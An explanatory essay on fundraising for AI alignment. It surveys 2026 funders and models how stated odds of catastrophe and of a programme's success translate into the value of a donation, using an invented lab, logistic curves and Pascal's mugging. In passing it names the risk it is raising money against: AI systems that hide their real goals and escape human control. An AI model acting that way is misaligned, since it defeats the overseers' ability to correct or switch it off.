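# Balancing Danger and Solvability in Fundraising for AI Alignment

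## The two claims in an appeal for alignment funding

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a UK government press release of February 2026, adds that the methods have to keep working "as AI systems become more capable". The field exists because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their rules. Training rewards a system for outputs its developers like, but it doesn't produce a readable list of the system's aims. Alignment researchers look for ways to train in the right aims, detect wrong ones, and supervise systems whose work people can no longer easily check.

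Alignment funding is meant to prevent loss of control, in which a system more capable than its makers pursues aims nobody meant it to have, and people can neither correct it nor switch it off. In the worst case, everyone dies. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* gives a wider list of extreme risks that donors worry about, including biological weapons, cyberwarfare and rogue AI systems. Only the last of these is squarely an alignment problem, since a perfectly obedient system can still help somebody build a weapon. People who work on the subject often sum up their worry as their p(doom), an informal term for someone's overall probability of an AI catastrophe, usually extinction or permanent loss of human control.

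A group raising money for alignment work has to make two claims. The urgency claim is that the danger is large, near or both. The tractability claim is that alignment work, or this group's work in particular, can reduce it. Most charities make similar claims, but an alignment group has no equivalent of a malaria charity's count of deaths before and after it hands out nets. Campos and Schiff point out that some of the harms may appear only in the future, which leaves little feedback on which strategies work. Donors therefore rely on stated probabilities to a degree that would be unusual elsewhere in philanthropy.

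### Who pays for the work

The field began with a small circle of private donors who supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, and it turned to the dangers of AI in 2005. Coefficient Giving is now by far the largest funder. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

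The best public list of other funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, an open grantmaking platform, last updated on 1 November. Its larger entries are listed below.

| Funder | Source of the money | Expected giving in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | $250 million |
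| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that does not seek donations | up to $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | A pool of more than a dozen donors | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and smaller backers | $45 million |
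| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $20 million |

Including the smaller funders that Manifund lists, the total is about $1.85 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. This total is uncertain. Some money is counted twice because it passes through two funders. The Longview figure is a target from hiring material that Longview has since taken down, and the OpenAI Foundation had still not published a list of its AI safety grants when Manifund last checked. The figures also cover AI safety broadly, including computer security, policy and training programmes, so funding for alignment research itself is smaller by an unknown amount.

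Governments provide far less funding. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project with public, corporate and philanthropic partners. The project awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that. In February the UK government promised a second round for the summer, but the institute now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. Two US science agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control.

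People of ordinary means can give too. Manifund takes donations for single projects on its site, and the Transformative AI Fund, successor to an older fund for small grants, is raising money from the public. Among larger funders, Longview opens its private funds to people giving more than $100,000, and Coefficient Giving is looking for partners who give more than $250,000 a year.

Some potential funding has not yet arrived. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the November IPO price. Many of the company's employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Nobody knows how much of this money will go to alignment, and charities working on poverty and animal welfare are seeking donations from the same people.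 Anthropic also plans a public benefit fund holding 5% of its shares, but Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, notes that the company means to keep much of its safety research in-house and has named AI's effect on jobs as one possible use of the fund.

For the writer of an appeal, the concentration of funding matters more than the total. When the research group FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in commitments, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), its principal supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all of which are in the table above. According to the July 2026 *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation have been in the field for a long time, and AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. The people who hold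 most of the money accepted the urgency claim years ago, so an appeal to them depends on the tractability claim. A newly rich engineer, or a reader with $100 to spare, may need to be persuaded of both claims.

### Three probabilities in one paragraph

Suppose an invented group, Greyfield Lab, sends out this letter:

> Within ten years AI companies may build systems smarter than any person, and we think people will probably lose control of them. Our twelve researchers are developing a test to detect when an AI system is hiding its real goals. If we raise $2 million, we have an even chance of making it work within three years. Your gift would help fund work that could affect whether humanity survives.

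The first sentence makes the urgency claim, with a date and a rough probability. The second and third make the tractability claim, which is about a test. The last sentence blurs the two claims, so the even chance of a working test starts to sound like an even chance of saving the world.

An appeal for alignment funding involves three separate quantities. Survival odds are the probability that humanity avoids an AI catastrophe, whoever prevents it. Programme success odds are the probability that a research programme reaches its own stated goal, here a working test. Marginal impact is the change in survival odds that one more gift, hire or project causes. This change is measured from the baseline risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if the funded work is not done.

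Greyfield's director could consistently hold all of the following views. Without the project, the odds of survival are 30%, so the baseline risk is 70%. The programme's odds of success are 50%. A working test would raise the odds of survival by only 0.1 percentage points, because companies might ignore it, another group might build one anyway, and a system that passes could still go wrong in other ways. A 50% chance of a 0.1-point gain is an expected gain of 0.05 points, or 1 in 2,000, for the whole programme. A $10,000 donation covers one two-hundredth of the budget. If it buys a proportional share of the effect, its marginal impact is about 1 in 400,000.

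So the director rates the first quantity low, the second middling and the third tiny, without contradicting anyone. Whether 1 in 400,000 justifies the funding depends on the stakes, which are enormous, and on what the alternatives cost. A reader who took "an even chance" to mean the world's chances has overestimated what the programme can do by a factor of a thousand. A reader could just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude from the 70% chance of catastrophe that Greyfield will probably fail, which the director never said.

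Coefficient Giving has granted up to $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, to Resolution, a new research organisation. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* makes the urgency claim that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, may arrive in the next few years. Its tractability claim is that AI systems can now do useful theoretical work, so researchers can partly automate the study of alignment. But Resolution describes its goal as either faster progress or "evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard". It could meet that goal by finding such evidence, and so lower everyone's estimate of the odds of survival.

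### How hard is the problem?

The two claims are in tension because both depend on how hard alignment is. If it is very hard, the companies building AI will probably get it wrong, which makes the danger great, but a team of twelve will probably get it wrong too. If it is easy, the team can manage it, but so can the companies, and the donor may wonder why the money is needed.

In 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a scale that has become the usual way of discussing how difficult alignment is. It runs from trivial to impossible, with three marks in between: the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP. P versus NP, open since 1971, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* explains that, on this view, research raises the chance of a good outcome by dealing with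 the scenarios one after another, starting with the easiest.

An appeal for alignment funding is hard to write if alignment is trivial, because there is no danger to describe. The same is true if alignment is impossible, since no research programme can succeed and the only thing worth funding is an effort to stop anyone from building the AI systems.

At the steam-engine level of difficulty, researchers can try their methods on today's systems, learn from what breaks, and expect the lessons to carry over. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that failure would still be possible in this case but that he does not expect it. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes this, arguing that governments and developers may not take the risk of extinction seriously enough to do even the manageable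 work. If this reply is right, the urgency claim holds even for an "easy" problem. But the main shortage would then be in getting known methods into use, so the group should offer to help with that rather than ask for money to discover new ones.

The Apollo level fits a funding appeal most naturally, because the task is huge and failure is a real possibility, but money and people produce progress. Hubinger thinks the evidence so far has not ruled this level out. He is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, though he allows that the truth could be close to that. The moon landings cost something like $200 billion in today's money, and no budget in the table comes near that, so at this level the tractability claim is strong for the field as a whole but much weaker for Greyfield alone.

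If alignment is as hard as P versus NP, the urgency claim is about as strong as it can be, but the tractability claim has to take a different form, because the field lacks an idea and money doesn't reliably produce ideas. A group can claim that its people are unusually likely to have the idea, which is hard for outsiders to check, or that ideas now cost less to produce. Resolution's plan to spend heavily on computing for automated theory is in effect a bet on the second claim.

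Hardly anyone raises funds by claiming that alignment is hopeless. Even Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist in the field, does not claim in *AGI Ruin* that the difficulties would defeat human science if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He argues that the first critical attempt has to work. Difficulty therefore depends on the time and number of tries available as well as on the problem, so a pessimist can ask for money to gain more of either. MIRI has moved from mathematics towards campaigning for a halt to the most advanced AI development.

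Few people would be certain of one difficulty level, and how they divide their belief among the levels matters when reading an appeal. Suppose Greyfield's director gives a 20% chance to the steam-engine level or easier, 40% to Apollo and 40% to anything harder, with survival odds of 90%, 30% and zero respectively. The average chance of survival is still 30%, as before. But of the 70 percentage points of danger, 40 come from cases in which the director expects everyone to fail, including Greyfield. The letter bases its alarm on all 70 points and its hope on the other 30, which are the ones a donor should ask about to learn what the work can achieve.

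### The hypothesis

This gives fundraisers a reason to avoid extreme estimates of the odds of catastrophe. One conjecture is that groups seeking money for alignment tend to state intermediate odds because extreme ones make either the danger or the remedy look unreal. If readers hear that catastrophe is 99% likely, they may stop believing that the recommended action would reduce the threat, a belief psychologists call response efficacy. An estimate of 1% may lead them to decide that the threat can wait.

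This hypothesis attributes a pattern of middling probabilities to shading, which means stating a probability that differs from the one the speaker believes, because of how the audience will react. But honest people could produce the same pattern. Anyone who spreads belief across Olah's scale, as the director did, ends up with an average inside it. Selection would also produce this pattern, because someone certain of doom or of safety has little reason to found an alignment group.

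Selection would be even stronger if effort raises the probability of survival along a logistic success curve, which is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steepest at 50%. The curve follows from measuring progress in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), so that each unit of progress adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the starting probability. One unit raises the probability of survival from 50% to about 73%, but from 1% to only about 2.7%. People who sincerely believe the chances are near even would then also have the most reason to ask for money.

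A test also has to specify which estimate is supposed to be pulled toward the middle. The marginal impact of an ordinary gift is too small to be middling, so any pull should appear in the stated odds of humanity's survival, the stated odds of the programme's success, or both. These odds may well differ. A group that gives humanity a 5% chance and its own project a 50% chance would count against the hypothesis on the first estimate and fit it on the second.

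## Calculating what a donation buys from the stated odds

A donor who knows the baseline risk and a group's odds of success can estimate the group's impact by multiplying the two:

impact = baseline risk × programme success odds

If the chance of catastrophe is 40% without the programme, and the programme has a 5% chance of preventing it, then paying for the whole programme raises humanity's survival odds by 2 percentage points. This formula works only if "success" means preventing the catastrophe. Most groups have a more modest goal, so the calculation needs a third factor: the share of the risk that disappears if the group reaches its goal. For Greyfield Lab, a working test would remove 0.1 of the 70 points of danger, or one part in 700, and 70% × 50% × 1/700 gives the same 0.05 points as before. Without the third factor, the answer would be 35 points.

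### When danger and solvability are independent

Multiplying the two probabilities is safe if they are independent, meaning that news about the size of the danger would not change anyone's estimate of the programme's chances. Suppose the danger depends mainly on how many companies build very powerful systems, and the programme is developing a check that works on any of these systems. If three more companies start building such systems, the danger increases but the check is no harder to develop.

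In this case, impact rises with both the baseline risk and the odds of success. Raising the baseline risk from 40% to 80% doubles the impact to 4 percentage points, and so does raising the odds of success from 5% to 10%. The best thing to fund would be a guaranteed way to prevent a catastrophe that was otherwise certain. A group that wanted to impress a donor who used this formula would therefore have a reason to state both numbers as high as it dared, rather than choose middle values.

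*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), by a University of Pennsylvania student choosing a career, is a full calculation of this kind. It assumes that each doubling of the field's research effort removes 5% of the risk. With a 0.75% risk of catastrophe, it values a career in AI safety at about $5 million a year in donations to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends. With a 0.38% risk, the value is about half that. The student had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, but in May one of its members pointed out that the group's estimate was 25%. The career's estimated value is proportional to the risk, so this correction would multiply it by about 33. The student now stands by the calculation only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply, so its method is more useful than its figures.

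Readers of the calculation also pointed out that safety research can do harm, for instance by making AI products easier to sell and so speeding up their development. The student suggested assuming a 90% chance that research cuts the risk by 10% per doubling and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, which averages to an 8% cut. If the two chances were equal, the average would be zero and the size of the danger would make no difference.

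### When difficulty affects both

The two probabilities are not independent if the same fact determines both, as the difficulty of alignment may well do. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) gives an example of how badly multiplication can then go wrong. A coin toss decides which of two puzzles goes into a box. One pays $1,000 but is practically impossible, with less than a 0.1% chance of being solved within the hour. The other is trivially easy and pays $1. The average prize is $500.50 and the average chance of solving the puzzle is about 50%, which multiply to roughly $250. Yet an hour spent on the puzzle in the box is worth less than $1, because the $1,000 prize comes only with the practically impossible puzzle.

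Greyfield's director is in a similar but less extreme position. The table below combines the director's views on how hard alignment is with guesses about how likely the team is to build a working test at each level of difficulty. These guesses are chosen so that they still average 50%.

| Difficulty of alignment | Director's credence | Baseline risk | Chance the test works | All three multiplied |
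|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine or easier | 20% | 10% | 90% | 1.8 points |
| Apollo | 40% | 70% | 70% | 19.6 points |
| Harder than Apollo | 40% | 100% | 10% | 4.0 points |
| Average or total | | 70% | 50% | 25.4 points |

Multiplying the averages gives 35 points, but calculating the three levels separately and adding them gives only 25.4. If a working test removes 1/700 of the risk at every level, the programme is therefore worth 0.036 points instead of 0.05, and a $10,000 gift raises survival odds by about 1 in 550,000 instead of 1 in 400,000. More than three-quarters of the value comes from the Apollo level, where the danger is large and the work can still succeed.

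A cruder model assumes that the programme's chance of success is 1 − r, where r is the baseline risk, so each extra point of danger lowers the chance of success by a point. The impact is then r(1 − r), which is 9 points when r is 10%, 25 points when r is 50%, and 4.75 points when r is 95%. It peaks at 50%, where the slope, 1 − 2r, is zero.

The exact position of the peak is uncertain, because nobody knows whether success odds fall point for point as the danger rises. If they fall faster, as (1 − r)², the peak moves down to a risk of 33%. If they fall slowly, there may be no peak below 100%. For example, if a programme's chance of success falls in a straight line from 20% when there is almost no danger to 10% when catastrophe is otherwise certain, its impact keeps rising up to a baseline risk of 100%. With any straight line, the peak is below 100% only if the programme's odds drop by more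 than half over that range. A group that puts the danger at 95% and still rates its own chances highly therefore needs to explain why its own team can solve a problem that it expects everyone else to fail to solve.

### The logistic success curve

The r(1 − r) model imagines one programme that either does the whole job or fails. In practice many people's efforts add up, and each gift gives the total a small push. The logistic success curve fits that situation better. Let P be the probability of survival and x its log odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). The slope of x with respect to P is 1/P + 1/(1 − P), which simplifies to 1/(P(1 − P)). Turning this upside down gives the effect of a small push in log odds on the probability of survival:

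dP/dx = P(1 − P)

This curve has the same hump as before because P is one minus the remaining risk. A push of 0.1 units multiplies the odds of survival by about 1.105, but how much this raises the probability of survival depends on the starting probability.

| Survival odds before | Survival odds after | Gain in percentage points | Share of the remaining risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10% | 0.1 | 0.1% |
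| 10% | 10.94% | 0.9 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 52.50% | 2.5 | 5.0% |
| 90% | 90.86% | 0.9 | 8.6% |
| 99% | 99.09% | 0.1 | 9.4% |

The last column shows how much this model differs from the student's, in which a given effort removes the same share of the risk, however high it is to begin with.

The peak is also broad. Anywhere between 20% and 80%, a push buys at least 64% of what it would buy at 50%. Greyfield's $10,000 gift was worth 1 in 400,000 at survival odds of 30%. The same push would be worth about 1 in 340,000 at 50%, but only 1 in 8.5 million at 1%. So choosing between 30% and 50% makes little difference to the gift's value, while going from 1% to 10% increases it by a factor of nine.

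Yudkowsky used the curve in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue about a company that is building trading drones and hasn't thought about security. One character argues that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. The other, a security expert, replies that a few tactful tips might improve the odds from 1,000,000 to 1 against to 200,000 to 1 against, which is five times better but still rounds to 0%. The expert would gladly work on a project that started at 15%. The same fivefold improvement in odds would raise that project's chance of success to about 47%, a gain in probability about 80,000 times as large.

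### Counting progress in log odds

By April 2022 Yudkowsky had concluded that humanity was so near the bottom of the curve that doubling its chance of survival would still leave it at about 0%. He proposed that people aim to help humanity "die with dignity", and he measured dignity in log odds of survival. Doubling any very small chance of survival earns one bit of dignity, where a bit is a doubling of the odds, or about 0.69 of the units used above. He published the proposal on April Fools' Day, but his pessimism was sincere.

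Yudkowsky changed the unit partly for morale, since progress too small to show up in a rounded percentage still shows up in bits. He also wanted to discourage people from backing a scheme that can work only if a convenient assumption is true, on the grounds that everyone is doomed otherwise. He objected that people who reason this way don't stop at one assumption, and that after making three, each with a 10% chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a probability of 0.1%. He also rejected gaining resources by telling supporters there was more hope than there was.

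Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher with a far lower estimate of the risk, disagreed with most of the factual claims but liked the unit. In the comments, he gave the example of researchers finding a practical way to make sense of what an AI system knows about the world. Someone who had put the risk of doom at 20% might lower it to 10%, while Yudkowsky might go from 99% to 98%. They seem to disagree about how good the breakthrough is, because one thinks it has halved the risk and the other thinks it has cut the risk by a hundredth.

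In log odds, the optimist and the pessimist nearly agree about how much the breakthrough helps, since both count it as about one bit. The optimist's odds of survival go from 4 to 1 up to 9 to 1, an improvement by a factor of 2.25, or 1.17 bits. The pessimist's go from 1 to 99 up to 2 to 98, a factor of 2.02, or 1.01 bits. They disagree about how likely survival was before the breakthrough, so it raises the optimist's probability of survival by ten percentage points and the pessimist's by one.

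Christiano also argued that the two should agree on the bits. Suppose humanity survives if the quality of its alignment research exceeds some threshold T, and our uncertainty about that quality follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with mean m and spread s. The log odds of survival are then (m − T)/s. More research raises m, and each unit increase in m adds 1/s to the log odds. This gain doesn't depend on T, so people who disagree widely about how hard alignment is can still agree on how much a piece of research helps. Another commenter compared this to working out a lock's combination in the dark, without knowing how many dials it has. Finding the first digit is worth 3.3 bits whether there are three dials or ten.

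The argument's neat result depends on the logistic distribution. With a normal distribution, the gain in log odds is larger for pessimists than for people in the middle. The gain in percentage points still peaks at 50%, but less sharply. A push at survival odds of 1% adds about a fifteenth as many percentage points as the same push at 50%, compared with a twenty-fifth under the logistic curve.

A donor choosing between two alignment groups can compare them in bits without first settling on a p(doom). If one project is worth twice as many bits as the other, it is the better buy for optimists and pessimists alike, as long as both projects would help about equally in easy and hard worlds. But a donor choosing between alignment and malaria nets needs a p(doom), because the comparison is in lives, and only percentage points of survival convert into lives.

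Bits are also a bad thing to maximise for their own sake. One critic of the proposal considered a gamble that leaves humanity with either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, with equal probability. The average chance of survival is 0.55%, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5%. But the gamble's average log odds match those of a guaranteed 0.32%, so someone maximising average log odds would choose the guaranteed 0.5% instead. Yudkowsky answered that log odds were meant as a short-run guide for people who expect many more opportunities to improve humanity's chances, much as a gambler with many bets ahead stakes only part of the bankroll on each. He agreed that the probability itself is what matters in the long run.

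### Pessimists who might be wrong

The logistic table treats each person's survival odds as a known position on the curve, but a pessimist may be unsure of their estimate. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the odds of survival are 1%, and sees a 10% chance that they are 50%. A push of 0.1 units is then worth 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2.5, or about 0.34 points. That is more than three times the 0.1 points in the table, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the case the pessimist considers unlikely.

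Averaging the odds first overstates what a donation buys. This person's overall estimate of survival is 5.9%, and a push starting from 5.9% on the curve would add nearly 0.6 points. That gain is too high because the estimate combines a terrible position with a good one, and the calculation treats them as a single position that is merely bad. A donor who hears only "about 6%" therefore can't tell what a gift would buy, and should ask which odds were averaged.

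When finm warned that a single best guess of a problem's difficulty can make extra work look too valuable, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who researches how to set priorities among causes, replied that it can also make the work look worthless. If the best guess is that the effort will fail, all of its value lies in the possibility that the problem is easier than it seems.

This also affects which projects to fund. A pessimist gets the most from work that would help if things turn out better than expected, and an optimist from work that would help if they turn out worse, because those worlds are nearer the steep part of the curve. This reasoning differs from the wishful thinking that Yudkowsky objected to, since it multiplies the hopeful case by its 10% probability instead of assuming it is true. It can still mislead if everyone follows it, because a neglected project at one end of the curve may be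 a better buy when most funders are already paying for work suited to the middle.

### Spreading success over doublings of effort

Another family of models can remove the peak altogether. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), which Cotton-Barratt wrote, deals with problems that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty they can't judge even to within a factor of ten. It assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty D. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem completely. Since nobody knows D, the model spreads its probability evenly over doublings between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. The chance that total spending of z will be enough is then

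chance of success = ln(z/x)/ln(y/x)

Each doubling of effort within the range adds the same amount to the chance of success. An extra dollar at z adds 1/(z × ln(y/x)) to that chance.

Suppose the world will spend $2 billion on alignment before it builds the first dangerous systems. A pessimist thinks the problem will cost between $1 billion and $1 trillion to solve, which gives the $2 billion a 10% chance of being enough. Someone less gloomy puts the range at $50 million to $50 billion, which gives a 53% chance. An optimist puts it at $2.2 million to $2.2 billion, which gives a 99% chance. In all three ranges the top is a thousand times the bottom, so all three people agree, despite their different odds, that an extra $10 million would raise the chance of success by about 0.07 percentage points.

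There is no peak under the even spread because it describes people who know too little about a problem to say which doubling of effort is most likely to solve it. Someone with an opinion will put more probability on some doublings than on others. If those probabilities form a hump, the peak returns, and extra money is worth most when total spending is close to the most likely difficulty. For a symmetrical hump, this is also where the odds of success are 50%, and a logistic hump gives exactly the logistic success curve. Cotton-Barratt expected real beliefs to form a smooth hump and offered the even spread as an approximation, rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range, so on that view the peak is gentle.

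The width of the range also matters, since each doubling would add half as much if the pessimist's range covered a factor of a million instead of a thousand. finm uses this to criticise a common argument for joining a cause: the world is not on track to solve the problem, one focused push would probably solve it, and nearly all the value is therefore at stake. People with an honest range of difficulties in mind should expect that their push will probably not make the difference. finm recommends a "moderate fatalism", in which a small contribution to the chance of success can still be worth the effort.

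In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022), Thomas Kwa suggests as a baseline that doubling the resources spent on a problem gives a 10% chance of solving it, which is also the figure a thousandfold range gives. He argues that most problems lie within a factor of ten of that baseline. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance, and he thinks even a Mars colony would be more tractable than that.

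Kwa excludes problems that may be impossible and problems that nobody has a plan for attacking. Both exceptions matter for alignment. A comment on his article cites MIRI's view that it sees no promising way to attack the core of the problem, and an even spread over doublings is the wrong model for anyone who agrees. The chance that alignment is impossible is easier to include, and Cotton-Barratt advised multiplying the result by the probability that the problem is solvable. A pessimist who thinks alignment is solvable but expensive can therefore value a gift as highly as an optimist does, while one who thinks there is a 60% chance that it is impossible should value the gift at 40% of that amount.

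The student's calculation also uses doublings and assumes that each one cuts the risk by 5%. That figure is the low end of a 5% to 10% range that a commenter had suggested under an earlier, similar estimate. On this assumption, a donation reduces risk most under the pessimist's odds, because 5% of a large risk is more than 5% of a small one. The reasoning is that if doom is nearly certain without any effort, any chance of survival must come from effort.

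This version can also be used to check a group's own numbers. The funders on Manifund's list expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. If we take that as the field's total effort, a $10,000 gift is about 8 millionths of a doubling. At 5% per doubling and a baseline risk of 70%, it raises humanity's survival odds by about 1 in 3.7 million. Greyfield's own figures implied 1 in 400,000, about nine times as much. Greyfield may well use money better than the field as a whole, but a donor can reasonably ask why. The check is rough because, as *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* notes, nobody has measured how much a doubling of research reduces the risk. The field's total effort also includes past years, and counting them would lower the estimate.

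### Whether to prefer middling odds

The three models can lead to very different advice about the same programme. In this table, each model is scaled to give 0.25 percentage points when the odds of survival are 50%.

| Survival odds | Programme removes a fixed share of the risk | Programme adds a fixed amount to the log odds | Difficulty spread evenly over doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
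| 10% | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Under all three models, if the programme is worth funding at survival odds of 90%, it is also worth funding at 50%. At 1%, however, the choice of model changes the programme's value by a factor of 50. We don't yet have the evidence to choose between the models, since nobody has watched a civilisation solve alignment or fail to.

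The logistic model is reasonable, though. A donor who thinks that difficulty drives both the danger and the chance of a remedy, and who has at least a rough idea of how much effort the problem will take, should give more for added effort near the middle of the curve than for the same effort near either end. That preference follows from wanting humanity to survive, not from a distaste for gloomy forecasts or a refusal to act on tiny probabilities. So it is not in itself a bias, and donors who hold it could fill the field with groups that state middling odds even if every group reported its odds honestly.

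The preference becomes a bias when the reason for it no longer applies. Suppose a group can show that its remedy would remove the same share of the danger whether the risk is 90% or 50%. A donor following the arithmetic would give more when the risk is 90%. Someone who still preferred the 50% case, without another reason to, would be responding to how the number sounds.

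## When the odds look too low or too high to fund

By its director's estimates, a $10,000 gift to Greyfield raises humanity's odds of survival by about 1 in 400,000, which could still be a good use of the money because so much is at stake. Many donors reject this reasoning because, with larger stakes, it would justify a chance of 1 in 400 trillion just as well, so a fundraiser who relies on it never has to show that the work does much good. Other donors see no reason to give if humanity will probably be fine anyway.

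### Pascal's mugging

People who object to appeals based on tiny chances often call them Pascal's muggings, after a thought experiment of Yudkowsky's. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, describes a mugger who threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim pays. The victim is almost sure that the mugger is lying, but the mugger can name any number. If the victim sees a 1 in 10^20 chance that the threat is real, and the mugger names 10^40 lives, then handing over $5 saves 10^20 lives on average. Unlike Pascal's original wager, which offered the infinite reward of heaven, the mugging uses only finite numbers, so the oddities of infinity can't explain the result.

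Nearly everyone would refuse to pay, but it is hard to explain why in terms of expected value. The victim could assign the story a probability small enough to cancel any number the mugger names, but then even very strong evidence couldn't make the story believable. If the mugger opened a portal in the air and spent a week visibly rescuing people on the other side, most of us would start to believe the story. A victim who had started at one chance in a number with ten billion zeros would have to keep assuming it was a hallucination.

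Comparing the payment with other uses of the $5 is more convincing. If vast hidden populations exist, the money has a tiny chance of helping them however the victim spends it, and giving it to a stranger in an alley is a poor way to try. Paying also leaves less for someone with a more credible claim, and rewards whoever is willing to make up the largest number.

These objections also apply to charities. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who turned Yudkowsky's story into a dialogue, argued that if a future with trillions of digital minds had even a 1% chance, cutting extinction risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth far more than a billion lives today. A fundraising appeal based on this calculation would support almost any project described as safety work, because hardly anyone could prove that the project reduced the risk by less than that.

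### What a charity has to show

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that donors should discount very high estimates of a charity's impact when the evidence for them is weak. *Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity*, a 2013 essay that MIRI funded, replied that competent work against extinction would still come out ahead after the discount.

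Karnofsky replied in the comments that he had always agreed with the title. He objected to charities that rely on the size of the stakes without a strong argument that they can make a difference. He compared a 1 in 10 billion chance of saving 10^30 lives with a 50% chance of saving one. Measured by expected lives saved, the first option is about 10^20 times better. But the donor may have overestimated the tiny chance, or overlooked the small chance that the one person saved will go on to have an enormous effect on others. Karnofsky also expected arguments nobody had yet thought of to narrow the gap. He wanted a strong overall case for a charity's likely impact, but left open how strong it had to be and whether MIRI had made one.

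He also wrote that many readers seemed to think a mugging-style argument was enough. Yudkowsky, who had invented the term for something he considered a fallacy, asked who these readers were. He gave two reasons for keeping such arguments out of the case against extinction. The first was that any projects with a medium-sized chance of preventing a catastrophe should be funded ahead of those with a tiny chance. The second was that anyone who says the probability can be as small as you like has stopped caring what the world is actually like.

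Another commenter offered an example, a recorded talk in support of MIRI whose audience had gone on to discuss chances of about 1 in 2,000. Yudkowsky promised to disown the talk's argument if it claimed nothing better than that. He then looked through the slides and found this calculation:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody eventually builds AI | 80% |
| AI without safeguards kills us | 80% |
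| We manage to build safeguards | 40% |
| Current work is the reason we manage | 30% |
| All four, as the slide gave it | 7% |

He didn't endorse the result, but he said sane people act on a 7% chance of a large payoff, for instance when they start internet companies. The two 80% figures bothered him more, though this was only his impression of one slide. He called them "a bit suspicious in their apparent medianness" and said this often happens when someone unconsciously adjusts an argument to sound reasonable. That is close to shading, except that the speaker doesn't notice doing it.

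The last of the four steps matters most to a donor. Yudkowsky thought 30% might be too low, because any later success would probably owe something to MIRI, which had started so early. His critic replied that this wasn't enough, because the donation would matter only if people survived with it and would have died without it. The critic had the stronger argument, since a pioneer can contribute to every later success and still make no difference if somebody else would have done the same work in time.

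In *How does MIRI know it has a medium probability of success?*, a discussion from the same year, Yudkowsky answered that hardly anyone else was working on the problem, so extra effort should produce progress, as it would on any neglected problem in mathematics. The questioner accepted that MIRI would make progress, but thought getting 80% of the way to a solution would be useless if everyone died first. They doubted that MIRI would succeed because there would be only one attempt and rival researchers had an easier task.

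Yudkowsky declined to give a number. He said people could work out the probability after the project had succeeded, and donors could judge which group was most likely to help without knowing anybody's absolute odds. He also complained that the question was a trap that made him look arrogant whatever he said. One colleague sympathised and thought it a pity that people can't politely claim high odds for themselves, but she pointed out that someone choosing between several groups needs such estimates. His complaint suggests that social pressure may lower a group's stated odds of its own success, whatever its effect on the stated odds of doom.

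### A fair chance for the whole effort, a minute one per dollar

In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley explains that working on a likely danger can still be a mugging, because what matters is the probability that your contribution changes the result. Imagine that God will toss a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin in exchange for your wallet. Hell has a 50% chance, but the stranger is almost certainly lying, so you should keep the wallet.

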